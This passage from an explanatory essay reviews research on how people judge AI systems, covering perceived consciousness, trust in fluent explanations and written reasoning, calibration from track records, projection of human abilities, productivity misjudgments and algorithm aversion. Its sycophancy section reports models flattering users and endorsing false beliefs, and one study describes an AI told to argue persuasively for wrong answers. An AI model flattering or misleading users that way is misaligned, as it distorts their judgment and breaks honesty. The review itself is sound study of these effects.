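Some researchers regard these attributions as plain error. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* calls them over-attribution, because chatbots have no body, no emotional grounding and no known physical basis for experience. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, and argues that many people who believe otherwise deserve blame for ignoring this. Peters excuses pretence, and even some irrational beliefs if they give people knowledge not otherwise available to them.

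Other researchers regard the question as open. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument based on the fact that people can often predict ChatGPT's reply by thinking of it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. Many philosophers take the success of this method on other people as evidence that beliefs and goals are real, so its success with ChatGPT may be some evidence too. The argument is much stronger for beliefs and goals than for feelings, since people can predict a chess program's moves from its goal of winning without supposing that it enjoys the game.

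Dismissing signs of experience in AI systems could also be a bias. Dreksler and colleagues warn that attributing too much experience to AI can lead to problems such as misplaced attachment, while attributing too little can lead to problems such as wrongful neglect. The median estimate among the AI researchers they surveyed was a 70% chance that AI systems will have subjective experience by 2100. If the researchers are right, dismissing every sign of experience will eventually lead to errors.

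There is no agreed test for consciousness, so no survey can establish that the public's average answer is too high or too low. Experiments can still show that people rely on poor cues. If adding "I might be wrong" to a chatbot's replies raises its consciousness ratings, and the system behind the replies is the same, then the wording is affecting the ratings. A similar experiment could test whether people deny AI consciousness partly because it is convenient. Researchers could tell half the participants that a conscious AI would have legal rights that made it expensive to use, then check whether those participants rated the same system as less conscious than the others did.

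Seeing a mind in a chatbot does not necessarily lead people to accept its wrong answers. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and Jia, 2026) examines how 270 US Reddit users judged an assistant built into the platform. Users who thought the assistant more intelligent also thought it more able, more honest and better intentioned. With perceived intelligence held constant, users who saw it as more humanlike still thought it better intentioned, but not reliably more able or honest. These are correlations between opinions that users gave at the same time. They suggest that people's beliefs about a system's intelligence matter more than their beliefs about its feelings in whether they accept its wrong answers.

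### From fluency and length to accuracy

A wrong answer from a language model can be long as well as fluent. A person who knows little about tax law will struggle to write a page about it, but a model can write one whether or not the content is correct.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. They measured a calibration gap, which is the difference in how well each kind of confidence matches the share of answers that are right. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

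Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and has an average internal confidence of 60%. A reader who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The reader also tells right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, even if the model's confidence was 90% on some questions and 30% on others. Lowering every estimate to 60% would remove the overconfidence but would not help the reader choose which answers to check.

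People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues chose explanations to match the models' internal confidence, so that answers likely to be wrong came with more doubtful wording. This works only if a model's internal confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It may also make a chatbot seem conscious, since admissions of doubt are among the cues that create that impression.

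Confident wording can also discourage people from looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one illustrated scenario and an AI's judgment of whether the behaviour in it was morally acceptable. The AI's step-by-step reasoning was written in hedged, neutral or confident language. Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds that a reader reported an error by about 40%, which would turn a 50% chance into 38%. It hardly changed how much readers trusted the AI or agreed with it, so asking people only about trust would not have revealed the effect.

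Signs of competence do not always improve people's judgments of an AI system. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, the Reddit assistant displayed either one function or three, with or without a brief rationale. Three functions made it seem more versatile, but did not reliably make it seem more intelligent or trustworthy. The rationale did not reliably make it seem more intelligent either.

### From an explanation to understanding

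People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower. An AI's explanation could create a similar illusion, because a reader can follow each sentence without being able to reproduce the argument or predict what the system will do next. I am extrapolating here from the work on everyday devices, but researchers have directly tested whether explanations make people accept wrong answers.

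Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people with school-level knowledge of science and mathematics and showed them answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, but the participants knew enough to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material alongside the answers. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues published.

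| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, so it seems to have carried some information. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences as small as those in the last column could easily be due to chance. The evidence that explanations make people accept more answers is stronger than the evidence that they make people accept more wrong ones. Even so, no group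 judged more than about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Earlier experiments summarised by Palod and colleagues give stronger evidence that explanations can mislead people. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI, whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same for language models, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies.

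The one-sided arguments in Palod's experiment show why an explanation can be weak evidence. One model answered the problems, and a different model then wrote an argument for each answer. The second model could argue for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one, so the existence of an argument was no evidence that the answer was right. The argument's quality might have been evidence, but judging it requires some of the knowledge the reader lacked.

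### Showing evidence instead

Sources give a reader something to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that asked online workers whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, reached a verdict and estimated its confidence. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The study focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

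Workers who saw only the search results and quotations judged 73.3% of these sentences correctly, compared with 69.3% for workers without help. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Workers who saw everything, including the reasoning, verdict and confidence, scored 84% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Overreliance appeared when the verdict came with supporting reasons or a confidence score. Neither the verdict alone nor the reasoning without a verdict clearly caused it.

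The evidence may have done less harm because workers had to decide for themselves whether a quotation supported the sentence. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the fact-checker may have found good evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the evidence was not misleading. Quotations that left out the contrary facts might do as much harm as a wrong verdict.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, workers from the same pool had become better at the task without help, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Seeing everything made them less accurate than having no help.

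### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users may see these steps or a summary of them. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, in 50 questions about simple arithmetic problems. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

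One problem concerned a runner who does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Readers had to find which earlier sentence had led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began planning what to work out first. Deleting the obvious candidate, a sentence that repeated the distances in the problem, made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

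The example also shows the limits of the test. A reader who chose the sentence with the distances had understood the arithmetic. Levy and colleagues measured what changed the model's next sentence, and that change need not affect the final answer. Readers can use written reasoning to check an answer, as they would check a proof, even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced the answer. But it isn't a safe basis for predicting how the model will handle a different problem, which depends on the actual process.

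Written reasoning has a weakness even as a way of checking answers, because people miss what it leaves out. Park and colleagues showed people reasoning with planted flaws and asked them whether it contained an error.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 16% |
| A missing step | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

Since 16% reported an error where there was none, the true detection rate for missing steps may be well below 39%. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from six models. Readers who agreed with the AI's verdict trusted it more and reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement reduces scrutiny, but finding errors could also have led readers to disagree.

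People respond to the display of reasoning as well as its content. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants who asked a chatbot for help found it less warm and engaging when it showed no "thinking", and felt it was making little effort or had little interest in them. Palod's participants accepted more answers when they saw the full reasoning, but rated reasoning and summaries as least helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer.

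### From agreement to quality

AI models often agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them when criticism would be more useful, which researchers call sycophancy. People may welcome it partly because agreement is normally informative. Suppose you think your business plan has a 50% chance of success, and an adviser who endorses 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones approves it. Your estimate should rise to 80%. If the adviser endorses 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, it should rise only to 51%. A user who sees only their own conversations can't easily tell which kind of adviser a chatbot is.

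*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, found that people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers, both when they read about hypothetical situations and when they talked to the AI themselves. They also had more confidence in the sycophantic model's ability and moral integrity.

Two later experiments suggest that people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. They first tested how often each version answered factual questions correctly while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version scored 81.9%,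 the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

Two hundred people then discussed topics such as the four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others used one to get feedback on emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test. Each experiment had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences. Which version people used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were.

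Very strong flattery can put people off. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as answers went from critical to neutral or affirming, but fell once answers became sycophantic. The fall seemed smaller in some scenarios about personal relationships. People may therefore discount blatant flattery but be more vulnerable to the milder agreement they get from an ordinary chatbot.

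*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million everyday conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could undermine a user's judgment. In such exchanges a user might come to believe something false, let Claude decide what was right or wrong, or let it make a personal decision for them. Severe cases of the most common kind, which could distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In conversations of this kind, Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented facts, which it rarely did. Users then built on the endorsement.

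The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to undermine judgment got a thumbs up more often than average. Training on human ratings can build this preference into models. However, in a test with 360 artificial prompts, a standard scoring model trained on human preferences did not strongly encourage or discourage the risky answers.

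The ratings don't prove that users preferred the risky answers, because users chose which conversations to rate and nobody knows how they would have rated safer answers. But the ratings varied with whether users seemed to notice the harm. Interactions in which users had apparently acted against their own values or judgment received fewer thumbs up than average, and many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted. Interactions in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received more than average.

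## How people learn to trust an AI too much or too little

People who use an AI for long enough can judge it by its results as well as its wording. Their trust then works like an estimate of how often the system is right. They start with an initial belief, revise it as they see more answers, and extend it to tasks they haven't tried. Errors at any of these stages can leave them with too much trust or too little.

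### How little a short record proves

Suppose an assistant answers 20 questions in a row correctly. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a run is (1 − e)²⁰. An assistant that is wrong on 14% of questions would do this about once in 20 attempts, so by the usual 95% standard the run rules out error rates above about 14%, but not lower ones. An assistant that is wrong on 10% of questions would produce such a run 12% of the time.

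| Correct answers in a row | Highest error rate still compatible with the run (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For long runs, dividing three by the number of answers gives nearly the same result. It would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row to show that a system errs less than once in a thousand.

In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, for example, the first ten suggestions were all correct. That result was compatible with an error rate of up to 26%, close to the 30% error rate in the suggestions that followed.

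These figures assume that the user catches every error. If the user notices only one error in five, 20 answers with no noticed errors are compatible with an error rate of almost 70%. The figures also assume that later questions resemble the earlier ones.

The effect of a system's record also depends on what the user believed beforehand. A common way to model this is to treat the starting belief as an imaginary record and add the real one to it. Suppose one user's starting belief is worth one right answer and one wrong one, and another's is worth 95 right and 5 wrong. Both then see four wrong answers in a row. The first user's estimate of the system's accuracy falls from 50% to 17%, but the second user's falls only from 95% to 91%. The second user is reasonable if the starting belief comes from a year of checked answers, but not if it comes from an advertisement.

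Luck in the first few encounters can strongly affect how much people trust an AI. If a system is right 95% of the time, about one new user in seven will see an error in the first three answers. If it is right 80% of the time, about half of new users will see three correct answers. Some people will therefore think worse of the better system. Those who give up after an early error won't see later answers that could change their minds, while those who trust a bad system too much will have more chances to notice its mistakes.

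A system's good record can also lead people to trust it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As with complacency, this trust need not be irrational, but it leaves users of a good system less prepared for its failures.

### Learning with and without the right answers

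In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how people revise their trust over five conversations with an AI. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and those in the first experiment got only 49% right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model. The researchers had told it to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether right or wrong. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

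The table shows how often people switched in the first three experiments. In the first two, the last question was one participants had felt unsure about. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Participants learned the right answers | AI had been right 4 times out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 0 out of 4 |
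|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People learned to rely less on a consistently wrong AI only when they found out the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times still persuaded 48% of participants to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An AI that had always been right persuaded 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. The third experiment is the most convincing because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two ran at different times.

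Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI mostly started high and fell when people learned about its errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the AI proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. This comparison probably understates the effect of a good record, because the AI argued for the correct answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. A comparison that allowed for this found a rise from 74% to 90%.

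Even without feedback, people could sometimes tell a good argument from a bad one. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, participants who received no feedback switched to the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting a bad argument did not make them more suspicious of the next one. In the second experiment, people who talked to a consistently wrong AI followed it as often as others followed a consistently right one, although they afterwards reported more errors than the other group did.

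The participants may not have been unreasonable. Jones and colleagues chose the questions so that every participant had been wrong about half of those in the first four conversations, and the AI disagreed with half of the participant's answers whether it was usually right or usually wrong. Participants who judged the AI by their own confident answers would therefore have seen a good AI and a bad one disagree with them equally often. In everyday life, people are usually right about things they are sure of, so an AI that kept contradicting them on those things would give them a useful warning. But people often ask an AI about things they don't know, and may find out the truth late or never. The experiment is a better guide to that kind of use.

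The AI in the experiment had instructions to persuade and permission to lie, so the 48% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary assistant misleads people when it makes a mistake. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message stating the AI's answer, only 16% to 19% of participants without feedback switched. Much of the effect therefore came from the arguments, which fits the earlier evidence that fluent text can make a wrong answer seem right.

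The fourth experiment also compared the AI with human advisers who had the same instructions. Across all conversations, people agreed in the end with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the AI's arguments may have been better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. When arguing for a right answer, it made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for the human advisers.

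### Guessing from one task to another

Even a user who checks every answer can try only a few of the things an AI might do, and has to guess about the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make these guesses the "human generalisation function". For any two questions, it gives a person's belief about whether the AI will get the second right after they have seen its answer to the first.

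To measure this function, they collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 kinds of task. In each example, a participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants saw no connection and kept their estimate. When they did see a connection, they reasoned much as they might about a person. For example, a correct answer to a simple question about colour hardly affected what they expected on a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower their expectations.

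This reasoning failed when the model's abilities did not fit the human pattern. The language model Llama-2 calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues point out that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still have a higher error rate in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. A user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, elementary calculus and advanced calculus. The user sees that the first model is limited, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets all 100 answers right. The user sees the second model succeed at advanced calculus, assumes it can do everything, and gives it all 300 questions, getting 200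 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model is still more useful if wrong answers do little harm, but it could be far worse if the user is designing a bridge.

They also tested eight models and found that the largest, GPT-4, matched people's expectations best when mistakes did little harm but worst when mistakes did very serious harm. This is weak evidence that better models make people overconfident, because the gap in the most serious case was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model scored 0.392. The scores also relied on a statistical model's estimate of what people would believe, and all eight AI models are now old.

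### Easy for people, hard for machines

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for an AI. People who assume this expect a system that solves a hard problem to solve easy ones too, and they take a failure on an easy problem as a sign that the system is bad at everything.

In one study, people and ChatGPT attempted 414 school mathematics problems. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. Other participants then predicted how either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person would do. They correctly expected a person's success rate to fall as the problems got harder for people. They also expected ChatGPT's success rate to fall, about half as steeply, but it did not fall at all. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when they saw it fail on an easy problem than on a hard one.

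Projection can persist even after people have seen the results of many decisions. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of easy and hard problems, this policy would solve 72% of them, compared with 66% if the AI were given everything.

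At the end, participants chose who should handle each kind of problem in future. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants assigned it every kind of problem and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box". A humanlike appearance seems to make projection worse, but each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

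Projection can also make people reject a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Half saw mistakes a person might have made, and half saw stranger but equally useless ones. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. An answer about where to install the seat is a more human mistake than one about baby food.

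After seeing the more human mistakes, 49% of participants chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% after the stranger mistakes. Only about 15 people (3.3%) and 6 people (1.3%), respectively, went on to use Dewey, so the evidence about actual use is weak. Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction to the stranger mistakes an error because Dewey was usually right, but the participants had seen only its mistakes. They also don't consider projection a simple bias, since people who know little about AI have to start from something, and they know other people best.

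*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against this. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that when people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, their predictions were closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual choice. So people may project both human abilities and human preferences onto AI.

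People sometimes judge an AI only slightly more harshly, or no more harshly, for mistakes a human would easily avoid than for mistakes on hard cases. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI meant to detect anyone near a railway track. Missing a barely visible person lowered its rating by about 30 points, and missing someone a human would easily have seen lowered it by only about 12 points more.

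In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the projection they had expected. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, and its failures were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing it fail on simple diagrams and 25 cents after seeing it fail on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

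These participants saw all ten attempts in order of difficulty, so the pattern of failures was easy to notice. The people who predicted ChatGPT's performance saw how it did on only one other problem. Projection may therefore matter most when people have little other evidence of what an AI can do. As Anthis and colleagues note, a calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

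The bids also fell surprisingly little as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Someone who took the observed success rates at face value and wanted to maximise their expected winnings would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Many of those who had seen nine successes out of ten probably bid too little, although some caution was sensible because ten attempts is a short record and participants had to write the descriptions themselves.

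### Misjudging how much time AI saves

It is often easier to find out whether an AI's answer is right than whether using the AI was worthwhile, because people who do a job with AI rarely learn how long the job would have taken without it.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers chose at random which tasks the programmers could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%.

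The programmers in METR's trial knew their own code very well and used tools that are now badly out of date, so the slowdown was not a general result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier trial at Google, estimated that AI made 96 engineers about 21% faster on a single assigned task, though with a wide margin of error. METR's trial is still important because people who had just finished the work were wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

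METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some programmers, and had trouble measuring the time spent by those who ran several AI agents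 at once.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but can't say by how much. The selection problem also makes it harder to check whether programmers still overestimate the benefit, because the trial is missing the people and tasks for which belief in the benefit is strongest. In those cases, the belief may well be correct.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on the judgments in question. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an afternoon, even though the project didn't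 really need one.

Some evidence suggests that even the lower figures are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR is inclined to think this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but it may have made them too cautious, or their work may differ from other people's. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater rise in value. METR could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. However, only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may not be typical.

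People can also be wrong about how often they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did so when they had the chance. Almost nobody predicted using it to work out which day comes two days after Monday either, but more than 21% did. People underestimated their use more consistently on easy tasks than on difficult ones.

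### When people reject an algorithm

People can also trust AI too little. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues named people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human. Anthis and colleagues summarise the pattern as people punishing a tool more harshly than a human adviser, even for minor mistakes.

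Logg and colleagues found the opposite in 2019. People changed their estimates more when they thought advice came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants had generally not seen the algorithm fail and so kept their initial trust in it, while Dietvorst's participants had seen evidence that could lower theirs.

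Research cited by Anthis and colleagues indicates that reliance also depends on whether people see a task as objective or subjective, whether they can override the algorithm, and whether its description makes it sound like a novice or an expert. An AI label can have different effects on different mistakes, as it did for the Greek teachers. Asking whether people in general like or dislike algorithms therefore has little point.

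Jones and colleagues found both patterns in one experiment. When people knew how accurate their adviser had been, an AI that had been right all four times persuaded 90% of them, and one that had been right only twice persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Two errors reduced the AI's influence far more than the human's, which is consistent with algorithm aversion. But an AI with two errors was still about as persuasive as a human with none, because the AI started from a much higher level.

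Judging a machine more harshly than a person for the same error can be sensible. A clerk who misreads a date will probably read the next one correctly, but a program that misreads a date because of a fault in its code will make the same mistake on every similar date. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see AI as more predictable than humans and so give its past performance more weight. This makes less sense for a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently on another day. To call the reaction a bias, a researcher has to show that people lost more confidence than the error justified, or that they chose a worse alternative despite knowing how well each option performed. Some of Dietvorst's participants chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better, which is good evidence of the second kind.

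Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection may help explain why some studies find aversion to AI and others find appreciation of it. If people treat ability as a single quantity, they may decide to use an AI for everything after it succeeds on a hard task, or not to use it at all after it fails on an easy one.

Another kind of evidence suggests that underreliance is common. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of research on people working with AI, Tong (2026) reports that human-AI teams tend to make worse decisions than the AI alone. When a person has the final say on a yes-or-no question, the team's answer differs from the AI's only if the person overrules it, so a team that does worse than its AI must have overruled more right answers than wrong ones. This finding is an average over many studies, so it can't show when people should have trusted the AI more, and it doesn't cover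 tasks where people supply information that the AI lacks.

### Cadets, the public and correct advice

Rejecting a system's correct output can be as deadly as accepting a wrong one. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

In Kahn and colleagues' experiment with aircraft, cadets from the United States Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice less often than the public did (3.9% against 9.0% of the easier trials with AI advice). This was despite the cadets having more right answers to lose, since they began with the right answer more often, at least in the practice trials. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often (44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public). Kahn and colleagues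 conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

The figures for correct advice are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they appear to count every trial in which the advice was correct and the person kept their answer, even if they had agreed with the AI from the start. The AI was right in about half of all trials, so the cadets' 44.4% of all trials is nearly 90% of those with correct advice. If all of these were rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly every trial with correct advice, although they had been right in 77% of the practice trials. The experiment therefore can't show that cadets and the public were equally reluctant to accept correct advice, or that either group rejected good advice more often than it followed bad advice. To test these claims, the researchers would need to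 count only the trials in which correct advice contradicted the first answer.

The evidence that cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice is stronger, but it doesn't show why they were better. The cadets had some training in AI and in military decisions, but they were also better at the task and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The difference remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which makes those two explanations less likely.

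Cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told that testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. These descriptions did not predict accuracy in the experiment, but outside it, a well-tested system usually deserves more trust. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but less likely to believe that it was more accurate than humans.

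### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Experts may find it especially hard to combine an AI's judgment with their own. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists high-quality AI predictions and found that their diagnoses became no more accurate on average. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading and treated the two as independent.

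Giving an AI's warning too little weight can change a decision. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a warning that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If the warning is independent of the radiologist's reading, the odds should rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. A radiologist who gives the warning half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only three, the square root of nine, and arrives at 43%. If the hospital orders further tests only when the chance is above 50%, this patient will not get them.

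A radiologist and an AI have usually looked at the same image, so their judgments are not independent. An unusual shadow may mislead both. When they agree, the AI's reading partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen, and a radiologist who treats it as a separate opinion will become too confident. The same person can therefore give an AI too little weight when it disagrees and too much when it agrees.

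The Danish physicians who trusted a urine test over an AI were similarly reluctant. The radiologists in Dratsch's study, by contrast, followed many of the AI's wrong suggestions, perhaps because its first suggestions had all been correct.

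## Why the risks of AI are hard to judge

A radiologist who overrules an AI can often find out later which of them was right. People who estimate how likely AI is to cause serious harm seldom get such feedback, because the harms are rare or have not happened yet, so they fall back on the shortcuts they use to judge other dangers. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) collects experiments on these shortcuts and applies the findings to catastrophes that could end humanity. At the time, nobody had run experiments on how people judge the risk of extinction. The studies in the essay concern floods, birds, dice and causes of death, so applying them to AI requires an inference that is better supported for some biases than for others.

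### Memorable incidents and injury rates

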